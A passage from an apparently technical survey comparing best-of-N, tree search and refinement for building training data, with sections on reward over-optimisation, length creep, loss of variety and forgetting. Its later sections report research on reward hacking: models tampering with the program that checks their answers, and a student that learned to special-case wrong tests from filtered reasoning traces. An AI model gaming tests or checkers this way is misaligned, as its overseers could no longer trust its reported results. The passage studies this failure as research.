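| On-policy, search explanations | 36.6 | 45% | 75% |

SFT improved performance in mathematics but nearly halved the share of legal moves. Its results on new games peaked early and then declined, while the on-policy student kept improving. We would expect this from the mismatch, although Molfetta and colleagues suggest that the SFT student was also forgetting earlier abilities. The two methods also used different learning rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on the student's own contexts.

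In the control, on-policy training without any search data produced 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained in mathematics, so search added only 2.7. The advantage of on-policy training over SFT also varied between models. Qwen3-8B won 55% of games after either type of training when it answered without long reasoning. With long reasoning switched on, SFT cut its win rate from 54% to 16%, while on-policy training raised it to 63%. For Llama-3.1-8B, on-policy training won slightly more games than SFT but scored one point lower in mathematics. A project that uses SFT on responses found by search should therefore test the student on prompts unlike the training data at several points during training, since training loss can fall even when this kind of damage occurs.

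## Tree search against independent sampling: the experiments

Researchers who use tree search to improve instruction following mostly train the student with DPO, which can use features of searched data that SFT can't. The most relevant SFT experiment is in *Boosting Policy and Process Reward Models with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025), where Chan, Xu and colleagues trained the same student on greedy, best-of-N and searched responses to the same pool of instructions.

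### One student, three sets of responses

The student was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The generator was the instruction-tuned version of the same model, and it answered about 78,000 prompts from a public collection. A 27-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. For each prompt, the procedure was as follows:

1. The generator writes a batch of complete responses at temperature 1. The one with the highest score goes into the best-of-N data set.
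2. MCTS continues from that batch. Each node is a paragraph, and the generator tests a new paragraph by finishing the response, which the reward model then scores.
3. The search stops when a response reaches 1.3 times the best score in the first batch, or after 20 iterations. The highest-scoring response so far goes into the searched data set.

GPT models judged the students' answers. The last row shows the generator's own results.

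| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy responses | 19.53% | 17.81% | 18.1% |
| Best-of-N responses | 21.93% | 20.49% | 22.9% |
| Searched responses | 23.05% | 25.03% | 25.9% |
| None (the generator) | 22.92% | 22.57% | 20.6% |

Training on tree-search responses produced the best student on every measure, but its lead over the best-of-N student is uncertain. On length-controlled AlpacaEval the lead is 1.1 points, and each AlpacaEval score has a standard error of about 1.2. The lead in uncorrected win rate is 4.5 points, which suggests that the tree-search student wrote longer answers. Longer answers may also explain some of its 3-point lead on Arena-Hard. On Arena-Hard and length-controlled AlpacaEval, best-of-N achieved about two-thirds of tree search's gain over greedy decoding.

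The comparison also gave search more computation. Search started with the best-of-N winner and replaced it only when it found a higher-scoring response, so the searched data could not score worse. Suppose the first batch had 16 responses and each of the 20 iterations added one more. Independent sampling with the same number of responses would then keep the best of 36. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 36 averages 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.8 for the best of 16. Extra samples alone would therefore explain some of the improvement in the data.

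As written, the stopping rule would skip the search on the prompts where the generator did worst, though these might have benefited most. The reward model's scores ran from about −10 to 20. If the best response in the first batch scores −2, the target is −2.6, which that response already exceeds.

These experiments don't show which data is best for teaching a model to follow explicit constraints. Of the methods they compare, Chan and colleagues report an IFEval score only for tree search. The student trained on searched responses scored 65.1%, while a student trained on an equally large sample of Tülu 3's SFT data scored 68.7%.

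Preference training had a much larger effect than the choice of SFT data. After SFT on searched responses, Chan and colleagues ran DPO on 55,000 pairs of the best and worst responses found for new prompts. The length-controlled win rate rose from 23.05% to 49.70%. They did not train on pairs from independent samples for comparison, so their result doesn't show that search caused the gain.

They also used the estimated values of the paragraphs in their trees to train a model that scores partial responses. Using this model to pick the best of up to 16 answers gave better results than using three ordinary reward models trained on other data. A project that needs such a scorer anyway gets more out of the compute used for search.

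### Searched solutions to reasoning problems

For a mathematics problem, a known answer makes it easy to filter sampled solutions, but some correct answers follow from faulty reasoning. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, use search to find solutions whose steps are also sound. They label each step of a finished tree with a value:

$$v_k=\max\left(v_{k-1}+\frac{1-v_{k-1}}{m_k+1}\,(1-2r_k),\;0\right)$$

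Here v_k is the value after k steps, starting from v₀ = 0, and m_k is the smallest number of further steps that reached a correct answer. The term r_k is 0 if any branch from step k reached a correct answer and 1 otherwise. A correct three-step solution has values of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If the second step is a dead end, m_k stays at 2 and the value falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

A network trained on these labels guides the next search. The student then trains by SFT on the solutions from the search that have correct final answers, the network trains on the new trees, and the cycle repeats. The main comparison was with ReST-EM, an earlier method that samples solutions without tree search and trains on those with correct answers. Each student trained on its own solutions to mathematics questions. The table shows accuracy on MATH, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and C-Eval Hard (difficult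 Chinese exam questions) after two rounds.

| Student | Training data | MATH | GPQA Diamond | C-Eval Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | None | 20.8 | 27.3 | 26.3 | 24.8 |
| | Sampled | 33.5 | 25.3 | 21.7 | 26.8 |
| | Searched | 34.3 | 27.8 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Mistral-7B (MetaMATH) | None | 29.3 | 27.8 | 9.9 | 22.3 |
| | Sampled | 23.9 | 26.3 | 22.4 | 24.2 |
| | Searched | 24.4 | 28.8 | 26.3 | 26.5 |
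| SciGLM-6B | None | 25.2 | 23.7 | 52.0 | 33.6 |
| | Sampled | 25.9 | 25.3 | 48.7 | 33.3 |
| | Searched | 23.9 | 31.8 | 52.0 | 35.9 |

Students trained on searched data scored 2.2 to 2.6 points higher on average across the three tests, but almost none of that lead came from MATH, the test closest to the training questions. On MATH, two students scored less than a point higher with searched data, and the third scored two points lower. The lead came from two small tests, and amounts to 5 to 13 questions on GPQA Diamond and 5 or 6 on C-Eval Hard. If search taught better mathematical reasoning, we would expect the clearest gain on MATH.

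Two other results also call for caution. The Mistral student reached 31.1 on MATH after one round of searched data and fell to 24.4 after the second, below where it started. And the untrained LLaMA-3 model already averaged 29.0 when the prompt included worked examples, the same as after two rounds of searched data without them. Some of its gain may therefore come from learning how to set out an answer. (The paper also gives ReST-EM's first-round average for LLaMA-3 as 17.22, although the three scores average 26.22. The printed figure makes search look much better than it was.)

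Search did better as a way of answering questions. With the same number of tokens, the trained system reached 48.5% on MATH, compared with 42.5% for self-consistency, which samples many solutions and takes the most common answer. Search can therefore improve a model's answers even when the solutions it finds are not much better as SFT data. Feng and colleagues similarly found that searched and sampled data produced nearly equal student models on school mathematics.

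DeepSeek's developers tried a similar loop while building R1 and listed it among their unsuccessful attempts in 2025. They used a trained value function to guide a search over reasoning steps, then trained both the model and the value function on the results. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, so they limited how far each node could expand, which could trap the search among poor solutions. They also found it hard to train a good value function for single steps, and the loop can't keep improving without one. They trained R1 mainly with reinforcement learning instead.

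### Searching over revisions of a failed response

SPAR, the method by Cheng and colleagues, searches over complete drafts instead of partial responses. It uses two copies of the same model with different training. The actor writes responses, and the refiner judges and revises them. Their example is a request for a story that ends with the sentence "The devil is in the details". With breadth-first search, it could go like this:

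1. The actor writes several stories. The refiner judges each one five times and takes the majority verdict. Suppose it rejects a version of Little Red Riding Hood that ends with a happy family dinner.
2. This story and the refiner's explanation of the fault become the root of the tree. The refiner writes several revisions. One puts the required sentence in the middle, and another puts it near the end but adds a moral after it.
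3. The refiner judges both revisions and rejects them. It then writes several revisions of each, using its explanation of what is still wrong.
4. One of the new versions ends with the required sentence, so the search stops. The original story and this version form a pair for DPO.

The two stories differ almost only in their endings. With independent samples, the accepted story might be Hansel and Gretel and the rejected one Little Red Riding Hood. DPO would then also raise the probability of everything else that distinguishes the accepted story from the rejected one, including the choice of fairy tale.

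Cheng and colleagues tested this argument with pairs of accepted and rejected responses that they constructed. In one task, the model had to write a story with a given first and last sentence, and the rejected story lacked one of them. Training raised accuracy when both responses in a pair told the same story, but lowered it below the original model's level when they told different stories. In another task, the model had to write a letter a given number of times, in capitals or lower case. The rejected responses were all in lower case. When the accepted ones were in capitals, the model quickly learned to use capitals but improved less at the task itself than when both were in lower case.

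These tests are good evidence that closer pairs help DPO, but they involve no search. To see whether search finds more successful revisions, Cheng and colleagues gave the refiner 200 failed responses to correct. GPT-4o judged the results, and every method except greedy decoding had the same budget.

| How the refiner worked | Successful revisions |
|---|---|
| One greedy revision | 69.5% |
| Revising one draft repeatedly | 71.0% |
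| Best of N revisions | 74.0% |
| Breadth-first search | 79.0% |
| Depth-first search | 79.0% |

Repeatedly revising a single draft was hardly better than one greedy attempt, so most of the benefit seems to come from having several branches. Search led best-of-N by ten responses out of 200, which is suggestive but could be due to chance. The lead was about twice as large when the refiner itself judged the responses, which is a reason to rely on the outside judge.

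The search expanded 3.7 nodes on average, well below its limit of 15. For LLaMA3-8B, the average fell from 4.3 in the first round of training to 3.4 in the third. Many failed responses evidently needed only a small correction.

In each of the three rounds, the actor trained with DPO on about 5,000 pairs, plus a small SFT loss on the accepted response. To test whether search also improves the trained actor, Cheng and colleagues repeated the training without tree search, and again without any refined pairs. The table gives the scores for LLaMA3-8B.

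| Training | IFEval, prompt-level strict | FollowBench, soft rate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial SFT only | 73.4 | 66.8 |
| Without refined pairs | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| Refined pairs without tree search | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| Full method | 78.0 | 68.8 |

Removing search lowered the score on IFEval by 2.0 points, or about 11 of its 541 prompts, and on FollowBench by 1.7 points. Refinement without search added only 0.6 points on IFEval but 1.4 on FollowBench. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the version without search also had fewer pairs overall and lacked pairs from difficult prompts, which need several revisions. The 2.0-point difference therefore probably reflects both better revisions and more of them.

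Because the actor trained mainly by DPO, the experiment doesn't show that SFT on the same revisions would help as much. A comparison with SELF, an earlier method that trains only on corrected responses, offers some evidence. With nearly the same number of training examples, SELF came within two points of SPAR on IFEval, scoring 76.0 against 78.0 with LLaMA3-8B and 68.0 against 69.7 with Mistral-7B. Self-rewarding, which uses pairs of independent samples, scored 61.0 with Mistral-7B. On FollowBench, though, SELF trailed SPAR by 4.0 points with LLaMA3-8B, and the methods differ in other ways, including the mixture of data they started from.

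### Pairs from samples and pairs from trees

In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of closer pairs more carefully. They wrote about 48,000 prompts, each with four, five or six checkable constraints. The 23 types of constraint included a ban on full stops and a minimum number of exclamation marks, and none came from IFEval.

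They made pairs in two ways, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both generator and student. For rejection sampling, the generator wrote 64 independent responses per prompt at temperature 1, and a program counted how many constraints each response met. For MCTS, each node was a short stretch of text. The generator generated four continuations at a time and completed each one four times. The average share of constraints met counted for 80% of a node's score, and the model's own rating of the content and tone counted for 20%.

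Sibling pairs from the trees shared an opening, unlike pairs from rejection sampling. Kim and colleagues matched the two data sets on the number of pairs, the number of different prompts and the number of constraints that the better and worse responses met. For example, they compared searched and sampled pairs in which the better response met four constraints and the worse met one.

They trained the student with DPO for one pass over the data and tested it on IFEval and on three new sets of about 500 prompts each. The new sets used IFEval's constraint types but had four, five or six constraints per prompt. Each score is the share of responses, 16 per prompt, that met every constraint. The table averages the results over all 24 matched comparisons.

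| Test | Sampled pairs | Searched pairs | Comparisons in which search led |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.5 | 78.0 | 19 of 24 |
| Four constraints | 36.5 | 38.1 | 22 of 24 |
| Five constraints | 19.9 | 21.0 | 21 of 24 |
| Six constraints | 13.0 | 14.0 | 20 of 24 |

Search led consistently, but by only 0.5 to 1.6 points, and Kim and colleagues doubt that this usually justifies the extra complexity. The best single results were also close. On IFEval, the best student trained on sampled pairs scored 80.06 and the best trained on searched pairs scored 79.97. On the four-constraint test, the best scores were 39.40 with sampled pairs and 40.58 with searched pairs.

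The advantage depended on how different the two responses in a pair were. The next table covers the training prompts with four or five constraints, and each row is the average of four comparisons.

| Difference in constraints met | Search's lead on IFEval | Search's lead on the four-constraint test |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Two | 0.3 points | 0.9 points |
| Three | −0.1 points | 0.9 points |

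We would expect this pattern if a shared opening removes irrelevant differences. The difference in quality is easy to learn from when one response meets four constraints and the other meets only one. But if the responses differ by a single constraint, most differences between two independent samples are unrelated to that constraint, so it helps for the two responses to share much of their text.

In practice, high-contrast pairs, whose two responses differ widely in how many constraints they meet, are usually the better choice. In one series that held the amount of data constant, students trained on sampled pairs with a difference of three, two and one constraints scored 79.0, 78.7 and 74.6 on IFEval. Rejection sampling also produced high-contrast pairs for more prompts than MCTS did, while MCTS produced low-contrast pairs for more prompts. A project with plenty of high-contrast samples therefore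 has little need for tree search. Search is more useful when nearly all the generator's responses are about equally good.

Kim and colleagues also ran SFT on only the better response from each pair, and compared sampled and searched data on instruction-following tests. Each row of the table averages two runs, one trained on prompts with four constraints and one on prompts with five.

| Training | IFEval | Four constraints | Five constraints | Six constraints |
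|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 27.8 | 14.2 | 7.3 |
| SFT, sampled responses | 74.8 | 28.3 | 14.8 | 7.4 |
| SFT, searched responses | 73.6 | 29.1 | 14.3 | 7.1 |
| DPO, sampled pairs | 78.9 | 37.3 | 20.4 | 13.5 |
| DPO, searched pairs | 79.2 | 39.2 | 22.4 | 15.6 |

With SFT, training on searched responses gave slightly worse scores than training on independently sampled ones on three of the four tests. Both kinds of data raised IFEval scores a little and barely changed scores on the harder tests, while DPO improved scores on all four tests. The better responses to five-constraint prompts met only four of the constraints, so SFT on them also taught the student to break a constraint. But the SFT results were just as weak with four-constraint prompts, where the chosen responses met every constraint.

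Programs graded all these answers, so the results show only whether the trained models followed the rules about form, not whether they wrote better stories or speeches.

### Why search might help

A student might learn more from searched data because the responses are better, the pairs are closer, the data covers harder prompts, or the search simply used more computation. Only some of these benefits require a tree.

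The strongest evidence that better responses help comes from Chan and colleagues' experiment, where searched responses had higher reward scores and produced a better student by SFT. When Kim and colleagues compared responses that met equal numbers of constraints, the advantage in SFT disappeared. The two experiments suggest that SFT benefits from search only if it raises the quality of the final responses, which sampling more and scoring more carefully can also do. Their results agree only loosely, however, because Chan and colleagues used a reward model and general preference tests, while Kim and colleagues used program checks.

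Greater similarity between the chosen and rejected responses can't explain a gain from SFT, which doesn't train on the rejected response. It is the best-supported explanation for a gain from DPO, since it helped both in SPAR's constructed tasks and in Kim and colleagues' matched comparisons. A project can get similar pairs without tree search by asking the generator to correct a failed response with as few changes as possible and keeping the correction if it passes. In SPAR, the refined pairs were only somewhat more alike than independent samples, with a text similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.85.

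Part of SPAR's gain probably comes from harder prompts. If one greedy revision succeeds on 695 of 1,000 failed responses and tree search succeeds on 790, search adds 95 pairs, all from prompts where greedy revision failed. Researchers could test this directly by training on tree-search revisions only for prompts that greedy revision also solves. If the advantage disappeared, it would have come from the additional prompts.

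There is some evidence that harder prompts aren't always valuable. Kim and colleagues trained students on equal amounts of data from prompts with four, five or six constraints. With sampled pairs, a student trained on four-constraint prompts scored 14.3 on the six-constraint test, while one trained on six-constraint prompts scored 12.3. With searched pairs, the scores were 14.4 and 14.5, so the disadvantage of hard prompts disappeared. It returned when the contrast between the responses was smaller, with scores of 15.7 and 12.8. In all these runs, though, even the better responses broke one constraint. A search that finds a fully correct response to a hard prompt could be more useful.

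The effect of computation is the hardest to rule out. In Kim and colleagues' set-up, expanding one node produced 16 finished responses. One expansion at each of the five levels would produce 80, compared with 64 for rejection sampling, and the search made several expansions per level. But more samples might not have closed the gap. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of samples from 4 to 64 for two kinds of pairs, performance levelled off at around 32. Search also beat best-of-N when Cheng and colleagues gave both equal budgets in their test of revision methods.

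Search can also use the same amount of compute more efficiently by giving more of it to hard prompts. SPAR stops as soon as a revision passes, so an easy prompt may take one or two attempts and a hard one up to 15, whereas best-of-N with a fixed N takes equally many for both. Independent sampling that stops at the first passing response gains much of the same efficiency, so it is a fairer comparison for tree search than a fixed N. For the lift note, a limit of 15 draws would find a passing note 99.5% of the time, which leaves tree search little room to improve. At a pass rate of 1%, the same limit would find one only 14% of the time, so revising the most promising failures could help much more.

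## How selected data can harm the trained model, and how to notice

Winning scores rise as a project generates more candidates, by sampling or by search. Some winners are as good as their scores suggest, but others score high because of errors in the scorer, and SFT trains the student to reproduce both. Selection can also change unscored properties, such as the length and variety of the responses and the student's other skills.

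### Responses that the scorer overrates

Suppose 2% of the generator's lift notes contain an invented phone number, and the reward model ranks these notes above all others because they look helpful. Best-of-N then selects such a note whenever at least one appears among the N samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^N. The share of training data with an invented number is therefore 8% for N = 4 and 73% for N = 64. A student that learned the N = 64 data perfectly would invent a number in 73% of its notes, up from 2%.

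The table also shows the effect on quality, assuming that the quality of the sound notes is normally distributed, that the reward model ranks them correctly, and that a note with an invented number is 3 standard deviations worse than the average sound note.

| N | Selected notes with an invented number | Average true quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | −0.06 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.72 |
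| 8 | 15% | 0.76 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.45 |
| 64 | 73% | −1.53 |

The reward model's scores keep rising down the table, while true quality peaks at around N = 8 and then falls sharply. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the problem, because this reward model picks the better of two random notes 96% of the time. If the trained model learns the selected data perfectly, three rounds of selection with N = 4 also bring the share of invented numbers to 73%.

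A rough calculation shows where the peak comes from. If a share q of samples has the flaw, a larger N raises the winner's chance of outscoring a fresh sample, N/(N + 1), but also raises the share of flawed winners, which is at most Nq. The difference between the two is largest at

$$N=\frac{1}{\sqrt{q}}-1$$

or about 6 for q = 2% and 31 for q = 0.1%. The best N therefore depends on how rare the scorer's worst mistakes are, which few projects know in advance.

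Selection does less damage when the scorer's errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality. True quality then keeps rising with N, but more slowly than the score. If score and quality have a correlation of 0.6, the highest-scoring of 16 responses is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in score but only 1.1 above it in quality. A fall in true quality as N grows therefore suggests that some bad responses get very high scores.

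In 2022, Gao and colleagues studied this problem by training small reward models to imitate a larger one, which stood in for human judgment, and then optimising against the small models. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which real annotators disagree. In that experiment, best-of-N gave worse results once N exceeded 16.

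*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats this kind of experiment. True quality declined more when the reward model was trained on noisy labels or less data. In some runs it fell from the start, so even a small N is not always safe.

#### When best-of-N is the right method

Recent theoretical results differ on whether best-of-N is a good way to use an imperfect scorer. In an earlier paper, separate from their work on sharpening, Huang and colleagues measured the scorer's error as the average squared difference between its scores and the true ones, and success as the average true score. By these measures, best-of-N is suboptimal unless the score is pass or fail. Their alternative penalises responses the generator is unlikely to write.

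Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that these are the wrong measures for reward models, which learn from comparisons between responses. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which response wins. They instead measure a reward model's error by how often it disagrees with the true ranking of two random responses, and success by win rate. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal. They also note that tuned best-of-N mostly outperformed Huang and colleagues' alternative in practice.

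In both analyses, too large an N does harm. Sriraman and Block therefore add a penalty based on how much of the selected distribution's probability exceeds M times the generator's. They prove that with a well-chosen penalty, performance doesn't decline as N grows.

Choosing at random from the top-scoring candidates is a simple procedure with a similar aim. Picking one of the top 8 out of 64 makes any kind of response at most 8 times as common, so invented phone numbers would reach about 16% of the data instead of 73%. In the example above, average true quality would be about 0.9, which is higher than ordinary best-of-N achieves at any N in the table, but the procedure requires 64 generations per prompt.

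Soft best-of-N, a related method, chooses among the candidates at random but makes high-scoring ones more likely, and a parameter λ sets how much the score matters. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, a suitable λ reached the same peak in true quality as ordinary best-of-N and largely prevented the decline after it. Finding a suitable λ still requires some measure of true quality.

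Another option is to subtract a penalty from each score. Ichihara and colleagues discuss two versions:

$$R(x,y)+\beta\log P_G(y\mid x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R(x,y)-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(1-\cos(e_y,e_{y^{(j)}})\big)$$

R is the reward model's score, β sets the strength of the penalty, and e_y is the text embedding of response y, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The first version favours responses with high probability under the generator, including short ones. The second favours responses that resemble the other candidates, so it combines a reward model with MBR selection. They show that a randomised form of the first version maximises the worst-case score over a limited range of errors in the reward model. Their randomised methods did better than many existing ones on two sets of preference data. Either penalty could still miss the invented phone number, because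 a few digits hardly change a note's embedding.

#### When a model judges its own work

Two judges can differ widely, as they did in tests of SPAR, a tree-search method in which a refiner model judges and revises failed responses. Cheng and colleagues tested several versions of the refiner on 200 failed responses. Both GPT-4o and the refiner from the third and last round of training judged the revisions.

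| Model that wrote the revisions | Correct according to GPT-4o | Correct according to the final refiner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| Refiner before self-training | 73.5% | 71.0% |
| Refiner after round 1 | 77.5% | 77.0% |
| Refiner after round 2 | 74.5% | 76.0% |
| Refiner after round 3 (the judge itself) | 79.0% | 90.5% |

GPT-4o rated the final refiner's revisions and GPT-4o-mini's equally, but the refiner rated its own 19.5 points higher. Its ratings of its earlier versions roughly matched GPT-4o's, so it was not lenient in general. Cheng and colleagues call this self-evaluation bias. The search probably contributed, because it stops when the refiner accepts a revision and so tends to end on responses that the refiner overrates.

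At least 13% of the revisions that the refiner accepted failed GPT-4o's check. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, but sudden disagreement between two judges is a good reason to stop and read the data.

#### Cheating that passes a filter

Programs can also accept bad responses, and the problem is worst on hard prompts. Suppose a program wrongly accepts 1% of all samples. If 30% of samples are correct, about 3% of the accepted ones are wrong. If only 1% are correct, half of the accepted ones are wrong, and drawing more samples doesn't change that share.

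*Countdown-Code* (2026) studies one way this happens, using tasks in which a model can either solve a mathematics problem or tamper with the program that checks the answer. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the SFT data, and about 1.2% of the examples still contained this cheating after filtering. According to *Countdown-Code*, as little as 1% can be enough for a student to pick up the behaviour. A filter with a low error rate can therefore still let through enough examples to teach the student to cheat, especially if reinforcement learning follows and rewards the cheating further.

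#### Checking the top scores before training

The clearest sign of over-optimisation is that scores from the scorer that picked the data rise while an independent measure stays flat or falls. A team can check for this before training by selecting from the same candidates with N = 4, 16 and 64 and having a person, or a judge from another model family, grade the selected responses.

Reading the highest-scoring responses is just as useful. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies a systematic version of this check to on-policy distillation, treating the stronger model's probabilities as a reward. The researchers sorted the untrained student's responses into ten equal groups by that reward, then measured each group's correctness, length, severe repetition and how often its responses hit the length limit.

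In the Qwen3-4B case that later collapsed, the stronger model gave high rewards to rare, pathological responses, and training made them common. Excluding such responses from the training signal let the student recover, and starting from a better-prepared student prevented the collapse. The same ten-group check works with any scorer and takes little computation because the scores already exist.

### Length and style creep

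Even a weak preference for length becomes visible after selection. The best of 16 responses typically scores about 1.8 standard deviations above average. If scores have a correlation of 0.2 with length, that response will be about 0.2 × 1.8, or 0.35, standard deviations longer than average. For responses that average 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, that is 21 extra words. Three rounds would add about 64 words if the spread stayed the same, although no one would notice much difference between any two candidates.

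Phrases spread in the same way, especially when a judge gives several candidates the same grade. Suppose 20% of lift notes include an apology, and five notes tie for first place each time. If the judge's slight preference for apologies decides the tie, 67% of the selected notes will contain one.

Two of the experiments described above showed signs of this. Wu and colleagues' student models wrote longer answers after every round of DPO. In Chan and colleagues' comparison, most of the searched data's lead on AlpacaEval disappeared after correction for length.

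The easiest check is to compare the selected responses with all the candidates for the same prompts. If the selected responses are 10% longer than the average candidate, the scorer favours length or something correlated with it. Counting the most common opening and closing sentences in both sets shows whether it also favours a particular style. This comparison is better than measuring the student's answers later, because it shows whether a change came from the selection or from the training.

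There are several remedies:

- Choose the best response only from candidates close to the median length for that prompt.
- Fit the scores to length across all candidates and subtract the part that length predicts.
- State the desired length in the prompt and have a program check it.

In experiments by Ichihara and colleagues, a version of best-of-N with a simple adjustment for sentence length did as well as or better than the more complicated penalties. This is encouraging, but they measured the selected answers, not a model trained on them.

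All these corrections can remove real quality along with the bias. A request for a detailed explanation may deserve a long answer, and a correction fitted to all prompts at once would lower its score. Comparing candidates only with others for the same prompt reduces this risk. Subtracting a linear effect of length leaves some bias if the scorer favours medium-length responses over short and very long ones.

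### Loss of variety over repeated rounds

A model trained on its own selected responses can lose variety for three reasons, only one of which involves the scorer. If the scorer gives one layout higher scores, each round of training makes that layout more common.

Another cause is a sampling temperature below 1, because the temperatures of successive rounds multiply. The table shows this effect on the bullet marks from the earlier example when no scoring is used.

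| Rounds at temperature 0.6 | Dash | Dot | Asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 4% |
| 2 | 87% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% | 0.02% |

Sampling at temperature 1 avoids this, though it also produces more errors for the scorer to catch.

Chance also removes rare kinds of response. If the generator formats one note in 5,000 as a table, a round with one response for each of 10,000 prompts contains two such notes on average and has a 14% chance of containing none. A student that then stops writing tables can't bring them back in later rounds, because its own samples are the only source of data.

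It is less certain how much this matters in practice. One round of selection didn't reduce useful variety in Aneesh and colleagues' chemistry study. But Zhang, Dai and Peng got poor results from training on solutions written by a fine-tuned copy of the model, and they blamed a loss of variety. Neither experiment tested many rounds of selection on instruction following.

One warning sign is a student that does better with one sample but no better, or worse, with the best of several. Another is growing overlap between responses to the same prompt. Self-BLEU measures this overlap by comparing each text with the others in a set, and a higher score means less variety. Cheng and colleagues used it to remove similar prompts from their data, and it works equally well for responses. The score depends on length, so comparisons between rounds should use responses of similar length.

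Some loss of variety is harmless. A student model can use only one kind of bullet mark, and it can write every lift note in the same layout if the notes are correct. The loss matters more for creative requests, and for any project that plans another round of best-of-N or reinforcement learning, because both methods need candidates that differ in quality.

The most direct remedy is to sample from the original model in every round instead of from the latest student. This stops the narrowing from building up but gives up much of the benefit of repeated rounds. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, chose to sample from the latest model because they found it far more efficient. A compromise is to use new prompts in each round and mix in responses from earlier rounds or another generator. This keeps some rare kinds of response in the data, but how well it works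 depends on the mixture.

### Forgetting other skills

The formula for best-of-N's divergence bounds how far the selected responses can move from the generator's, but only on the training prompts. SFT changes weights that the student also uses for everything else. Training on a thousand rounds of perfect lift notes could make the student worse at translation without changing any measurement on lift notes.

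Lin and colleagues studied this with OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model by current standards. They trained it on conversations with SFT, then ran repeated rounds of best-of-N, in which a reward model selected responses and they used SFT to train the model on them. The prompts came from a data set about helpfulness and harmlessness. Between rounds, they tested the model on skills that the training didn't cover.

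As the reward rose, performance on French-English translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined, so testing it only after the first round would not have shown the problem.

They compared several remedies, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training with LoRA, and penalising changes to the model's outputs. All of them reduced forgetting but also gave up some reward. Model averaging offered the best trade-off in nearly every case. It combines the weights before training, θ₀, with the weights after it, θ:

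$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

Setting α = 1 gives the trained model, and α = 0 gives the original. Trying five values of α requires five evaluations but no further training, which makes averaging a good first remedy. They also found that using different values of α for different layers improved the trade-off further, including with DPO and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

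Mixing in some of the original pre-training data was less effective than averaging. Even with four times as much pre-training data as alignment data, mixing did worse on two of three tests. The pre-training dataset is so large that the added text was only about 0.01% of it.

Training on selected data does not always cause forgetting. Cheng and colleagues found that three rounds of SPAR maintained or improved results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Whether a model forgets can depend as much on the training method as on the data. In Molfetta and colleagues' 2026 board-game study, SFT led one student model to make more illegal moves in unfamiliar games, but on-policy training on the same explanations did not.

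To notice forgetting, a project needs to run a fixed set of tests, unrelated to the training prompts, on the original student and again after every round. The tests should cover whatever users will still want the model to do. A falling score on one small test may be noise, but a decline over several rounds, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment, is much less likely to be.

### Traits that pass through a filter

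Responses that pass a filter can still have traits it doesn't check for, which come from the model that wrote them or the prompt that model received.

#### Honest answers that taught cheating

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini on simple programming problems. Each prompt included test cases, one of them wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating that case specially. The researchers counted such special treatment as cheating. The experiment had four steps:

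1. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing the wrong one. The model cheated in 28% of its responses.
2. The researchers drew ten responses per problem and selected honest ones. They removed any remaining cheats with a judging model and inspected the data by hand.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest responses, with the system prompt removed.
4. They tested the new model on further problems of the same kind.

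The trained model cheated significantly more than the original model, even though every final answer in its training data was honest. When the researchers left the system prompt in the training data, cheating fell, as one would expect from training on honest answers.

The likely explanation is the reasoning that preceded the answers. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. One included the idea of adding a special case to satisfy the wrong test, followed by a decision to write the correct program first. The program passed the filter, but SFT also trained the student on every token of the reasoning. Without the system prompt, the student learned to generate reasoning about passing tests without being asked.

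The effect also appeared in other models trained on the same responses, so it is not limited to students that share the generator's weights. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training, but in every model, removing the system prompt led to more cheating than keeping it.

The evidence is limited. The training data contained only 146 examples, and the judging model had missed two or three cheats that the manual inspection caught. The researchers tested only this task and a multiple-choice version of it. They also didn't train a model on the programs alone, which would have shown whether the reasoning was responsible.

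This matters for ordinary projects because developers often give the generator extra instructions and leave them out of the training data. A developer might tell the generator exactly how the checker will grade a lift note, keep the notes that pass, and train on them paired with the plain request. If the generator's reasoning covers how to satisfy the checker, the student may learn to reason the same way. The safest options are to generate with the same prompt users will send, or to filter the reasoning as well as the answer. The experiment supports keeping the prompts the same but didn't test filtering the reasoning.

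#### Preferences hidden in numbers

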